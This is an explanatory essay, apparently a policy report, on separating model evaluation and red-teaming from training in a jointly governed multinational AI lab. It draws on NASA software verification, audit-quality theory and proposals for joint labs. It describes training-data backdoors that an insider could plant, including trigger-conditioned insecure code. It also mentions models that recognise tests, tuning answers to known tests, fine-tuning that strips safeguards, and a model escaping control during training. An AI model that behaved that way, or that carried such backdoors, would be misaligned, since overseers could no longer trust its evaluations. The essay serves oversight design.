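# Separating evaluation and red-teaming from training in a joint AI lab

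## The question and the terms it needs

A joint AI lab is an organisation in which several states, called its member states, fund, staff and govern the training of one shared AI model. Cost is one reason for states to pool resources. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

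Suppose three states, A, B and C, share an AI lab. State A has the most people with experience of large models, so its staff train the model. All three governments want to use it in their ministries and hospitals, but someone must first judge whether it is safe. A's staff know the model best because they built it, but they also have the most to lose if it is judged unsafe. Testers from B and C would have less at stake, but they would start out knowing much less about the model. Should the testers come from member states other than the one whose staff trained the model?

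### How a lab makes and tests a model

An AI model of this kind is a large network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During training, software runs examples through the network, measures the errors in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors, repeating this a very large number of times. Later rounds of training shape how the model responds to users, including which requests it refuses. Because the model's abilities aren't written in by hand, nobody can simply look them up afterwards. The training team chooses the data, runs the training and adjusts the model. It also saves copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, which let an investigator work out at what stage of training a behaviour first appeared.

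The evaluation team measures what the model can do and whether it is safe. A capability evaluation tests the limits of what the model can do, for instance whether it can find security holes in real software or guide a novice through making a pathogen. A safety evaluation tests how the model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests, whether it misleads its users, and whether its safeguards hold. The team needs both results because a broken safeguard matters much more on a model that could do serious harm.

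Red-teaming is testing in which people try to make the model fail or misbehave. If the model refuses a request, a red-teamer might rephrase it or split it into smaller steps that each look harmless. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill and persistence, whereas a fixed set of questions gives much the same result whoever runs it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once released. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. A verdict of "safe to use" therefore depends heavily on judgement about which tests to run, how hard to push and how to interpret an odd result.

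### Why separate the testers from the builders

People tend to judge their own work kindly. NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent reviewers to check the software of the agency's most important missions, partly because developers may have conflicts of interest or unintended biases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, describes how members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. As a release date approaches, safety staff also come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. A joint lab might escape some of the commercial pressure, but it would also face political pressure, because it is hard to bring bad news to a government that has promised its voters a national success in AI.

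The other reason is tampering, a risk made worse by the involvement of several governments. An insider on the training team who secretly works for state A could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, by adding doctored examples to the training data. For example, the model might write sound code unless a request mentions a system that only state B's defence ministry uses, in which case it would leave a security hole in the code. If the same insider also runs the tests, they can make sure the model passes.

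Separate testers might not catch this. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing by question and answer alone is unreliable for finding backdoors, because nobody can try every possible input. They add that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Access to the training data helps an investigator look for poisoned examples.

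These two reasons support different remedies. If the worry is that people judge their own work too kindly, almost any separate team is an improvement, including one from state A in a different building with a different boss. Only the worry about tampering or national prestige justifies testers from another country. The value of foreign testers thus depends largely on how much these particular states distrust one another. A may also have reason to distrust testers from B, who might copy the weights and take them home, or fail a good model to slow A down.

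### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" is a vague word, and software engineers have done the most to make it precise. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), which NASA uses, software is checked by a body separate from the developer in technical judgement, management and budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written by a US committee that reviewed Space Shuttle software, sets out what each of the three requires.

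Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of it, without influence from the developers. They should also use their own tools. If that is impractical, they should separately test any tools they share with the developers, because a fault in a tool could hide a fault in the system.

Managerial independence means that the checkers work for a separate organisation from the one that develops the system. They decide what to examine, which methods to use, which problems to pursue and when to do the work, within the project's overall timetable. The committee thought such a team works best if it presents its findings to the developers and the management above them at the same time, so that nobody can soften the findings before they reach management.

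Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Without it, a manager who dislikes the results can stop the checking by moving the money elsewhere.

All three kinds of independence can exist inside a single country. The National Academies committee described one US Navy laboratory writing software for the Trident submarine programme while a separate naval laboratory checked it. A joint lab could add a fourth kind, national independence, in which the evaluators come from, and answer to, a different member state from the training team. If the training team is from state A, a tester from state B whose promotion depends on a director from A does not meet the second condition.

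A mixed team can also look more independent than it is. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud and phishing and prepared test data in Kiswahili. The published record shows no case of Kenya running a model itself. Kenya's staff received credit as co-authors, but this does not show that they could have repeated the test on their own. Adan and colleagues therefore require an independent evaluator to have the means to run and repeat tests, and institutions stable enough to keep doing so, as well as freedom of judgement and publication. By that standard, B's team would need its own computing power, or at least computing power that A could not switch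 off.

### Three levels of access

An evaluation team's access limits what it can find. The usual terms for types of access follow Casper and colleagues, who adapted them from software testing. With black-box access, the team can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, it can inspect and experiment on the model's weights and internal activity. Grey-box access covers the many partial arrangements in between. The remaining category, "outside-the-box" access, covers information about how the developers made the model, including training data, logs, checkpoints, documents and conversations with the staff who did the work. A plainer name for it is development access.

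| Level of access | What the evaluation team can use | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard question sets, red-teaming by hand, automated searches for harmful prompts |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity | Attacks calculated from the model's own mathematics, study of its internal workings, retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
| Development | Data, logs, checkpoints, documents, staff | Searches for planted or harmful data, review of the training methods, tests aimed at gaps in the builders' own testing |

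A team can have development access without white-box access, and vice versa. It could have all of the model's weights without knowing what data the model was trained on, or read all the training logs without access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box work with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that the model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as both and compare the answers. This might reveal a difference, but a finite number of questions cannot rule one out. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model internally represents which kind of user is talking. Finding no trace of the distinction there would be much stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. Retraining the model can also reveal problems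 that black-box testing misses. Several experiments they cite found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures, exposing harmful capabilities those measures had suppressed and a black-box tester would never see.

Deeper access increases the risk of a leak, which matters a lot if the evaluators answer to another government. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run any analysis they like on the weights without being able to copy them, but concede that making an interface both flexible and secure enough is still a research problem. Secure rooms on the developer's premises are a low-technology alternative. International on-site inspection already has a precedent in the nuclear field, where Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80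 countries, who visit facilities in person.

Much of their case rests on what each technique can do in principle. How much a real team with a deadline gains from extra access has to be measured, and at least one controlled experiment has done so.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

Access and independence pull against each other, and a definition from accounting gives a way to see both at once. Linda DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the "market-assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and "report the breach". Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. "Market-assessed" refers to how outsiders perceive the auditor. Without that qualification, and with a faulty model in place of faulty accounts,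 the definition becomes:

**chance that a fault comes to light = discovery probability × reporting probability**

Discovery probability is the chance that an evaluator finds a fault that is there. Reporting probability is the chance that an evaluator who has found a fault reports it. Take some invented numbers for A's own staff, who know the model well but are in no hurry to embarrass their government. They would find a given fault with a probability of 0.8, and would report it, once found, with a probability of 0.5:

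0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

The testers are very good at finding faults, yet the fault stays hidden six times in ten. Outsiders who reported everything they found would do better if they found more than 40 per cent of faults. They could therefore know a good deal less than the testers and still do better, but a team with only a chat window and two weeks might well find too few.

Multiplication also means that a high value of one factor cannot make up for a near-zero value of the other. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) offers some evidence for this from ordinary business. It tested a model in which the competence and independence of companies' internal auditors interact, and the results supported the importance of having both.

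Montenegro and Bras (2018), in their survey *A Review of the Concept and Measures of Audit Quality*, tie discovery to the auditor's competence and reporting to the auditor's independence. For AI models, access belongs with competence, since even a brilliant evaluator can do little with a model that the training team withholds. Access therefore mainly improves discovery, while independence mainly improves reporting, but the effects overlap. The National Academies committee valued technical independence because reviewers who are new to the work catch subtle errors that developers miss, so independence also improves discovery. Access can affect reporting too, because evaluators who depend on the developer for it have a reason to keep quiet.

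According to Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, DeAngelo expected auditors to report problems because an auditor who covers up for one client risks losing all the others if the truth comes out. A large firm with many clients therefore has the most to lose. (They found her link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a problem much vaguer.) This reasoning does not apply to a joint lab, whose evaluation team has exactly one client, so the team needs some other incentive to report. National independence could provide one, because B's testers would answer to a government that suffers if a fault in the model stays hidden.

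Montenegro and Bras collect objections to the formula, including one from the accounting scholars DeFond and Zhang that it reduces auditing to spotting and reporting violations, when quality is a matter of degree. This objection applies with more force to AI, where danger also comes in degrees and there is often no written rule for a model to break. The formula also has no term for false alarms, so an evaluator from B who reported a serious fault in every model A trained would score a perfect 1 on both factors.

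No joint AI lab, including a new European one, has yet had staff from one member state train a model and staff from another test it. The evidence has to come from fields where people separated builders from checkers for other reasons: spacecraft software, aircraft certification, company accounts, nuclear weapons design and, lately, AI companies. Even there, the two probabilities are hard to measure, because faults that nobody finds leave no record, and those that someone finds but keeps quiet about usually come to light only after an accident or a lawsuit.

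## What plans for a joint AI lab say about who tests the model

Several researchers have drawn up plans for joint AI labs, some detailed enough to fix voting shares and the location of data centres, but they have given much less thought to who would test the model. The philosopher William MacAskill attached a draft treaty to one of the most concrete plans, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse,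 2025) describes a project under the US government alone. It is the only one of the three plans that assigns the checking to particular teams, though its project would not be a joint lab.

| Plan | Who would train | Who would test | Who could keep the model out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | One or more companies under contract | Not named | Member states, by denying it a two-thirds majority |
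| Abecassis and colleagues | Staff at a few shared sites | Not named | Founding members choose the form of release; no veto specified |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The project's technical teams | The technical teams, with separate audit and risk-monitoring teams | A board of technical experts |

### Votes on release, but no named tester

In Forethought's plan, nine founding members would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to train the model. The treaty defines a safe model partly as one that has been "extensively tested and evaluated", but does not specify who must do the testing. A member state that wanted to train its own model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations would need the project's approval, and would have to accept oversight to confirm that the model could not do much of the work of AI research by itself. The project's own model would get no such outside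 check. Members would later agree a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and could use it to appoint a tester. Until then, the contractor would presumably test its own work.

The plan is much more specific about who could block a release, although its two versions differ. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that follow the project's rules 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. In the main proposal, deploying a model requires two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could stop it. The draft treaty doesn't require the founders' consent, so the United States could release a model against the wishes of all eight other founders if enough of the remaining shareholders agreed.

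It might not even need them. Companies can buy shares but get no votes, and the treaty does not explain how to count shares without votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other shares counted, the US share of the vote would be:

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5 per cent

That is just over two-thirds. A tester from the Netherlands or Japan could then find a serious fault, report it to every member and still see the model released.

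The plan also includes physical safeguards to prevent the United States from seizing the project. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be unlocked only with the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The encryption would also complicate testing, since an evaluation team that needed white-box access would first have to get that consent. A government with a kill switch but no testers of its own would depend on the contractor to tell it when to use the switch.

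The lack of a named tester is especially awkward because, under one clause, members are supposed to set rules that prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country. A training team could plant a secret loyalty as a backdoor. If an American company trained the model, the other founders would have good reason to want their own people to check it for backdoors.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that Western states set up in 1964 to run a shared satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an American company called COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The buyer was therefore separate from the builders, but it came from the most powerful member state. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and needed another 12.5 points for important decisions. For some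 of these, including launches, it needed only 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many. The European members could therefore delay a launch but could not block it if those three sided with the Americans. If a joint lab used the same rule, testers from a minority of states would have about two months to persuade other members to support them.

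Abecassis and colleagues leave more to the founding members, who would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. But they suggest that members share the expensive first stage of training and that companies in each country then adapt the result. Each adapted version would need its own testing, because retraining can undo a model's safety measures. Approval of the shared model would not cover the versions that hospitals in B and ministries in C ended up using.

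They also argue that states with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology. They count this as an advantage because it spreads the benefits more widely than a single state would. But it's a problem for an evaluation team that wants to hold a model back, because the team would have to convince several impatient governments, each with its own reasons to want the model.

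### Named checkers inside one government

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan addresses the risk that a model could be dangerous before anyone releases it. Someone could steal it, its developers could misuse it, or it could escape their control during training. The plan sets checkpoints before the main training run, after it, before the project uses the model internally, and whenever the model gains access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical teams must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going further is safe. A board of technical experts must then approve it by a supermajority.

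Two other groups check the technical teams. An internal audit team makes sure that they follow the safety rules and looks for weaknesses in their methods. A risk-monitoring team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but takes no part in deciding how to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report in which the US National Research Council called for a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them, because people who have to weigh costs and benefits may bias their estimate of the danger. The council did not recommend separate staff, fearing that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate staff anyway, given the stakes, and proposes regular meetings, perhaps weekly, so that the groups keep sharing information.

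Most of this would transfer to a joint lab. The audit and risk-monitoring teams could come from B and C, and the board could include experts from all three states. The emergency brake, which would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, would be harder to transfer. Longer halts would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the checking teams quickly review the request. Sabotage would be a much greater worry in a lab shared by rivals, such as the one Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. If a Chinese engineer stopped an American-led training run, the Americans would have only a few hours to decide whether the engineer had found a real danger or was following orders.

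*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as precedents for such a lab's protocols and decision-making. The comparison fits the idea that the danger begins inside the lab. Evaluators would then need checkpoints and logs during training, because a team that first sees the model shortly before release would be too late to judge whether training it was safe.

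### The European Future AI Initiative

The nearest thing to a real joint AI lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European countries, including France, launched in Paris a few days ago, on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private venture for "sovereign" AI research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is a non-profit organisation. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years, alongside computing time on public machines. *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), from the automated news digest Le Fil IA, gives the computing time as 100 million GPU hours a year. It adds that the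 European Commission supports the lab, which will study new kinds of AI such as models of the physical world.

GPUs are the chips used to train AI models. A hundred million GPU-hours a year equals about 11,400 GPUs running day and night, less than half the 24,000 that Abecassis and colleagues list for Jupiter, a German supercomputer. They also project, very roughly, that a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027, counting the hardware. EFAI will therefore probably not build one of the world's most capable general models soon, so tests for extreme abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are less pressing. Tampering remains a risk, because an insider can plant a backdoor in a fairly modest model.

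If the €800 million is part of the €1 billion, private partners are paying for most of the lab. A tester from another member state would be independent of the training team's government but might still depend on the same sponsors as that team, and those sponsors may want a model they can build products on.

EFAI is also supposed to be open. If that includes publishing the weights, anyone from any country with enough computing power could run white-box tests. But nobody can take back published weights, so the most important tests would still have to happen before publication.

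European law gives only limited help. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most advanced models responsible for assessing large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. EFAI has not trained a model yet, so its founders can still decide who will test its models before anyone's prestige depends on the results.

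### What testers lose by moving away from the builders

Testers could do their job less well if they are separated from the people training the model. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worry that an international AI Safety Project, a large research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build advanced models. Researchers may understand a system better when they work close to its developers, and the developers need some safety experts of their own. The project is for research, but the paper counts evaluating a model's characteristics as safety research, so the objection also applies to an evaluation team.

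In the audit formula, testers who understand the system less well have a lower discovery probability. The formula doesn't include the other loss, which is that a training team without safety experts may build more faults into the model. Even excellent testers in another country might then be catching problems that a safety expert on the training team would have prevented. Ho and colleagues present this only as a possibility and offer no measurements. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which have an obvious interest in keeping their safety staff, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

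Their remedy is to give safety researchers at the companies dual appointments, or advisory roles, in the international project. In a joint lab, an evaluator from B might spend half the week with A's training team. That evaluator would learn which data the team had filtered in a hurry and which fixes it didn't trust, little of which might ever be written down. But the evaluator would also be helping to build the model they were about to judge, alongside people they would have to keep working with. Dual appointments therefore raise the discovery probability but somewhat lower the reporting probability. The reporting probability would fall less if nobody helped to train and test the same model. Someone who helped to train one model could test only later ones, and would then know how the lab works without having to judge their own work.

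Ho and colleagues also argue that researchers can develop evaluations and red-teaming methods with black-box access, while studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. This is reasonable for research into methods, but it doesn't work for deciding whether a particular model is safe, because a backdoor planted in this year's model will not be in last year's.

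The experts at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues favoured separation. The twenty-two participants met to discuss risk models, which are structured estimates of how an AI system could lead to harm and how likely that is. They warned that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit that developer, and suggested independent verification and validation as an example to follow. This is expert opinion, and they did not test whether separate auditors find or report more problems. The warning also concerns organisations, so it doesn't strictly rule out one person with two jobs. But an evaluation team that helped A repair the model in March and certified it in June would be doing what the participants warned against.

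Some of them proposed that developers produce the first version of the risk model and that outside evaluators check, challenge or extend it with information of their own. In a joint lab, A's training team would write down why it believed the model was safe, much as in the safety cases that Hastings-Woodhouse wants, and evaluators from B and C would look for flaws in its argument. This might preserve more of the builders' knowledge without anyone doing both jobs. It works best against honest mistakes. An insider who had planted a backdoor would leave it out of the document, so the evaluators would still need enough access to search for things nobody had told them about.

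### An evaluation body outside any lab

The testers could also belong to an organisation that has no part in the lab. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) worry that developers who choose their own evaluators will favour lenient ones. The consortium they propose could assign evaluators instead, based on what each does well. Each evaluator would write a report recommending that the developer's system pass or fail. For the most advanced systems, red-teaming would continue throughout training. The consortium might hide the evaluators' identities from the developer so that nobody lost future work by failing a model, although the field is so small that the developer might guess who they are.

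A body that tests models for many developers would solve the problem of a joint lab being its tester's only client, because the body could lose its other clients if it covered up for one of them. It would also have less reason than B's government to slow A down.

An outside body loses this advantage if there are no other developers. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build advanced AI, and Forethought's plan also aims for at least a temporary monopoly. The outside body would then have only one client, and its staff would have had little chance to practise on comparable models.

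An outside body would probably get less access too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want it to include people from around the world, since a consortium that served one nation's priorities would struggle to get other countries to cooperate. But a wider membership would make A, B and C less willing to let its staff inspect their weights and training data, because some of those staff would come from countries they regard as rivals. The body might end up well regarded but limited to black-box access.

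Involving many countries would not guarantee candid findings either, because governments can jointly soften bad news if each has a reason to. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. But participants noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports had tended to understate how fast the climate was changing.

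Much of the testers' independence would depend on who paid them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't choose a funding source, because fees would make the consortium depend on developers and subsidies would make it depend on governments. They see promise in CERN's arrangement, in which richer states contribute more but every state has one vote. The larger contributors have sometimes sought influence to match their payments, mostly without success. A joint lab could use the same rule for its evaluation budget even if it kept the testers in-house.

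The idea now has some official support. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called in September 2026 for compulsory testing before release, with qualified outside experts given enough access to assess the risks properly. The signatories also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI reached agreed danger thresholds. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, but the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not. The proposed body would also start without the United States and China, which did not sign and have most of the world's AI computing power.

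France, where EFAI was launched, did sign a more modest text on 9 November, along with eight other states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The Dutch government published the full text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories support "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but through existing networks rather than a new body. The developers promise to help independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves a company plenty of room to carry on as before. The declaration puts national authorities in charge of oversight. A joint lab would answer to several of these authorities at once, each belonging to a government that owns part of the lab, and the declaration has no rule for cases where one authority passes a model and another fails it.

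## Independent checking of software at NASA

NASA has had a separate organisation for checking software since 1993. Its staff don't write the software they check, and the managers who need that software finished don't direct or fund their work. NASA's experience shows how these three kinds of independence work in practice and how hard they are to keep. It can't show what national independence would add, because the checkers and developers all work for the same government.

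### From the Challenger accident to a building in West Virginia

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986 led NASA to set up a separate safety office that year. A leaking seal in a booster rocket caused the accident, but NASA's software soon came under review too. In 1988 a National Research Council committee learned that the company that wrote the shuttle's software had also carried out its verification and validation. The committee wanted organisations outside both the shuttle programme and the centres developing the shuttle to do that work, according to *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit of NASA's spending on such checks by its Office of Inspector General.

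NASA only partly separated the checking of software from its development. A later National Academies committee, which looked at the shuttle software in 1992, found two layers of checking. Each company that wrote software had its own checking team, which answered to different managers from the developers. Two outside contractors then checked selected parts, one of them concentrating on the software for ascent and descent. But these contractors reported to NASA at the same level as the developers, while the Air Force and Navy sometimes had checkers report to a group outside the programme. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center answered to the centre's director, but it got part of its money for this work from the shuttle programme.

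NASA dates its present independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme to 1993. Congress had already decided its location by requiring NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an IV&V centre. The building in Fairmont, West Virginia, was ready in 1994. Twenty years later the programme had 273 staff, 224 of them contractors.

A non-profit company attached to the university owned the building and had agreed to pay for its upkeep, but NASA paid instead, spending about $82.8 million over 20 years. In the 2013 financial year, running the facility and the programme cost $12.3 million of a $37.5 million budget. The next year, NASA identified 17 projects whose software most needed independent checking but could afford to check only 13. The other four included a satellite for measuring ice sheets and another for relaying data from spacecraft, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*,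 which carries the inspector general's announcement.

A joint lab could have the same trouble if it gave state B the evaluation centre as compensation for putting training in state A. B's politicians would have a reason to defend the centre's budget, but they might care more about the jobs and the building than about the tests.

Local political support can help an independent checker when its funding is threatened. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting IV&V's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, with most of the remaining money going to software for missions to the Moon and Mars (Beard, 2025, *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*). The office of Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia senator, said she would oppose any cut that affected the centre's workforce or mission.

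IV&V now belongs to NASA's Agency Technical Authority, a programme that oversees engineering and safety across the agency, and gets most of its money from a much larger account for safety, security and mission services. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $2.12 billion for that account. Congress provided $3.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress therefore rejected most of the proposed cut, but the account's total does not guarantee IV&V any particular share. The Fairmont centre is still open, and the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request*, a briefing on the request for 2027, lists it among NASA's sites.

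Financial independence kept project managers from changing the checkers' budget, but the government could still cut it. In a joint lab, a state that paid most of the bills could likewise weaken the evaluation team by cutting its budget, without interfering in any test. The founders could make this harder by fixing the team's budget for several years in the treaty.

### Five arrangements, from separate to embedded

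The usual reference for this kind of checking is IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It requires the same technical, managerial and financial independence as the National Academies committee does. IEEE (2005) adds that checkers must be free to send their findings to the programme's managers without direct or indirect pressure from the developers and without needing their approval.

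The 2004 edition of the standard grades five common arrangements. IEEE (2024) has since replaced that edition with one that also covers hardware and whole systems.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation chosen by the company that manages the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
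| Integrated | A separate organisation whose staff work beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the developers and checking that they follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE links the choice of form to the damage a failure could do. Regulations generally require the classical form when an error could kill people or destroy a mission, while the modified form suits software that is important but less critical.

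A joint lab whose director hired both the training team and a separate evaluation company would have the modified form of independent checking. IEEE counts this form as fully independent financially because the checkers have their own budget. The National Academies committee was more doubtful because the checkers and developers get their money and instructions from the same organisation. NASA's experience in 2025 supports the committee's doubts, because it showed that a separate budget is easy to cut.

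The integrated form gives up some technical independence for speed. The checkers read unfinished work and comment on it in the developers' meetings, but they still answer to someone else. The Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further its checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. The advantage of the internal form is that the checkers can easily talk to people who know the system.

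AI companies now use "embedded" for outside evaluators who work inside the company. IEEE uses "embedded" only for the developer's own staff, so its nearest term for these evaluators is "integrated".

None of the five forms depends on nationality, so IEEE would class testers from B as internal checkers if the head of A's training team controlled their work and pay.

### What the checkers receive, and when

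NASA requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for human spaceflight, for projects that will cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and for projects carrying a significant amount of radioactive material. Some cheaper projects also need it, for example because a failure would be especially damaging. If the IV&V programme can't afford to check one of these projects, the project must pay for the work from its own budget or get a formal waiver.

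Rules like these only work if the checkers know which projects exist. In 2003 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not given the IV&V centre a complete list of its projects, SpaceRef reported. The managers of one microgravity research facility decided that it needed IV&V only after the auditors raised the matter. An evaluation team in a joint lab would likewise need a list of every training run, including those that A's staff called experiments.

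The checkers join a project no later than the review where it settles what the whole system must do. They first negotiate a plan with the project. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the IV&V programme's own procedure, requires this plan to set out what data the two sides will exchange and what rights the checkers have to see proprietary and classified information. The plan must also identify any security clearances they need, which take a long time to get. In a joint lab, this might be the hardest document to agree on, and the best time to negotiate it would be before A's staff had a model to protect.

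From then on the checkers follow the software through development, receiving the requirements, then the design, the source code, and finally the test plans and results. For an AI model, this would be roughly white-box and development access combined. At each stage they consider whether the software will do what it should and avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond when something goes wrong. They also check that the design covers each requirement, that the code implements the design, and that a test covers the result.

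NASA's handbook cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999, as a mission that suffered from software problems and too little independent validation. A ground program calculated the effect of the thrusters in imperial units, while the navigation software was written for metric ones. Each program could look sensible when read on its own, but a checker who compared both with the written requirement would have had a good chance of spotting the mismatch.

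Much of this method depends on written requirements and readable code. A checker can trace a requirement to fire an engine for 40 seconds to a particular line of a program, but can't do the same for a model, whose behaviour comes from its weights. The method transfers best to the ordinary software around the model, such as the programs that select training data or block dangerous requests. These are worth checking because an insider could tamper with them too. The model itself is harder to check because nobody can list everything that a general-purpose AI system should not do.

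### When the developer disagrees

The checkers record each problem they find and grade it by severity. The IV&V team gives problems in the two most severe grades an extra internal review before the developers see them. This review takes time, but it reduces false alarms, which DeAngelo's definition of audit quality leaves out. It would be especially useful in a joint lab, where A's staff might suspect B's testers of exaggerating.

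The project manager must then respond to each issue and track it until it is closed. NASA's *SWE-179*, the handbook page on this duty, lets the manager accept, defer or reject an issue, so the checkers can't order a repair. It advises giving reasons for deferring or rejecting an issue. The two sides should try to reach a consensus.

In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts, because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the managers, who were responsible for the schedule and also had the last word on safety, did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding from NASA headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would own the technical requirements,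 and only it could grant exceptions to them. The separate funding addressed a weakness that the National Academies committee had noticed ten years earlier, when it found that safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for money.

NASA now has such technical authorities. The Administrator, who heads the agency, delegates the power to the chief engineer and the chief of safety, among others. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* specify that technical authorities get their funding independently of the projects they oversee. If they disagree with a project's managers, the dispute goes up both chains of command one level at a time until someone settles it. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* describe how both sides present the disagreement together. Managers must add their written decision to the project's record, and a dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far as the Administrator.

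A joint lab could copy most of this procedure, but it would have no Administrator. Final appeals would go to a council of member states, where A might have the most votes and the most to lose from a delay. The written record would then matter more than it does at NASA. If every member government automatically received it, B and C could refuse to use the model in their own ministries even after losing the vote.

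### Does independent checking find more faults?

In the early 1980s the Software Engineering Laboratory, a research group linked to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, tried to measure what IV&V achieved. According to Page's *Methodology Evaluation*, the laboratory added IV&V teams to two projects that began in October 1979 and compared them with two similar projects from the previous year without them. All four projects produced ground-support software for satellites. A typical project of this kind took about 16 months and produced 57,000 lines of code.

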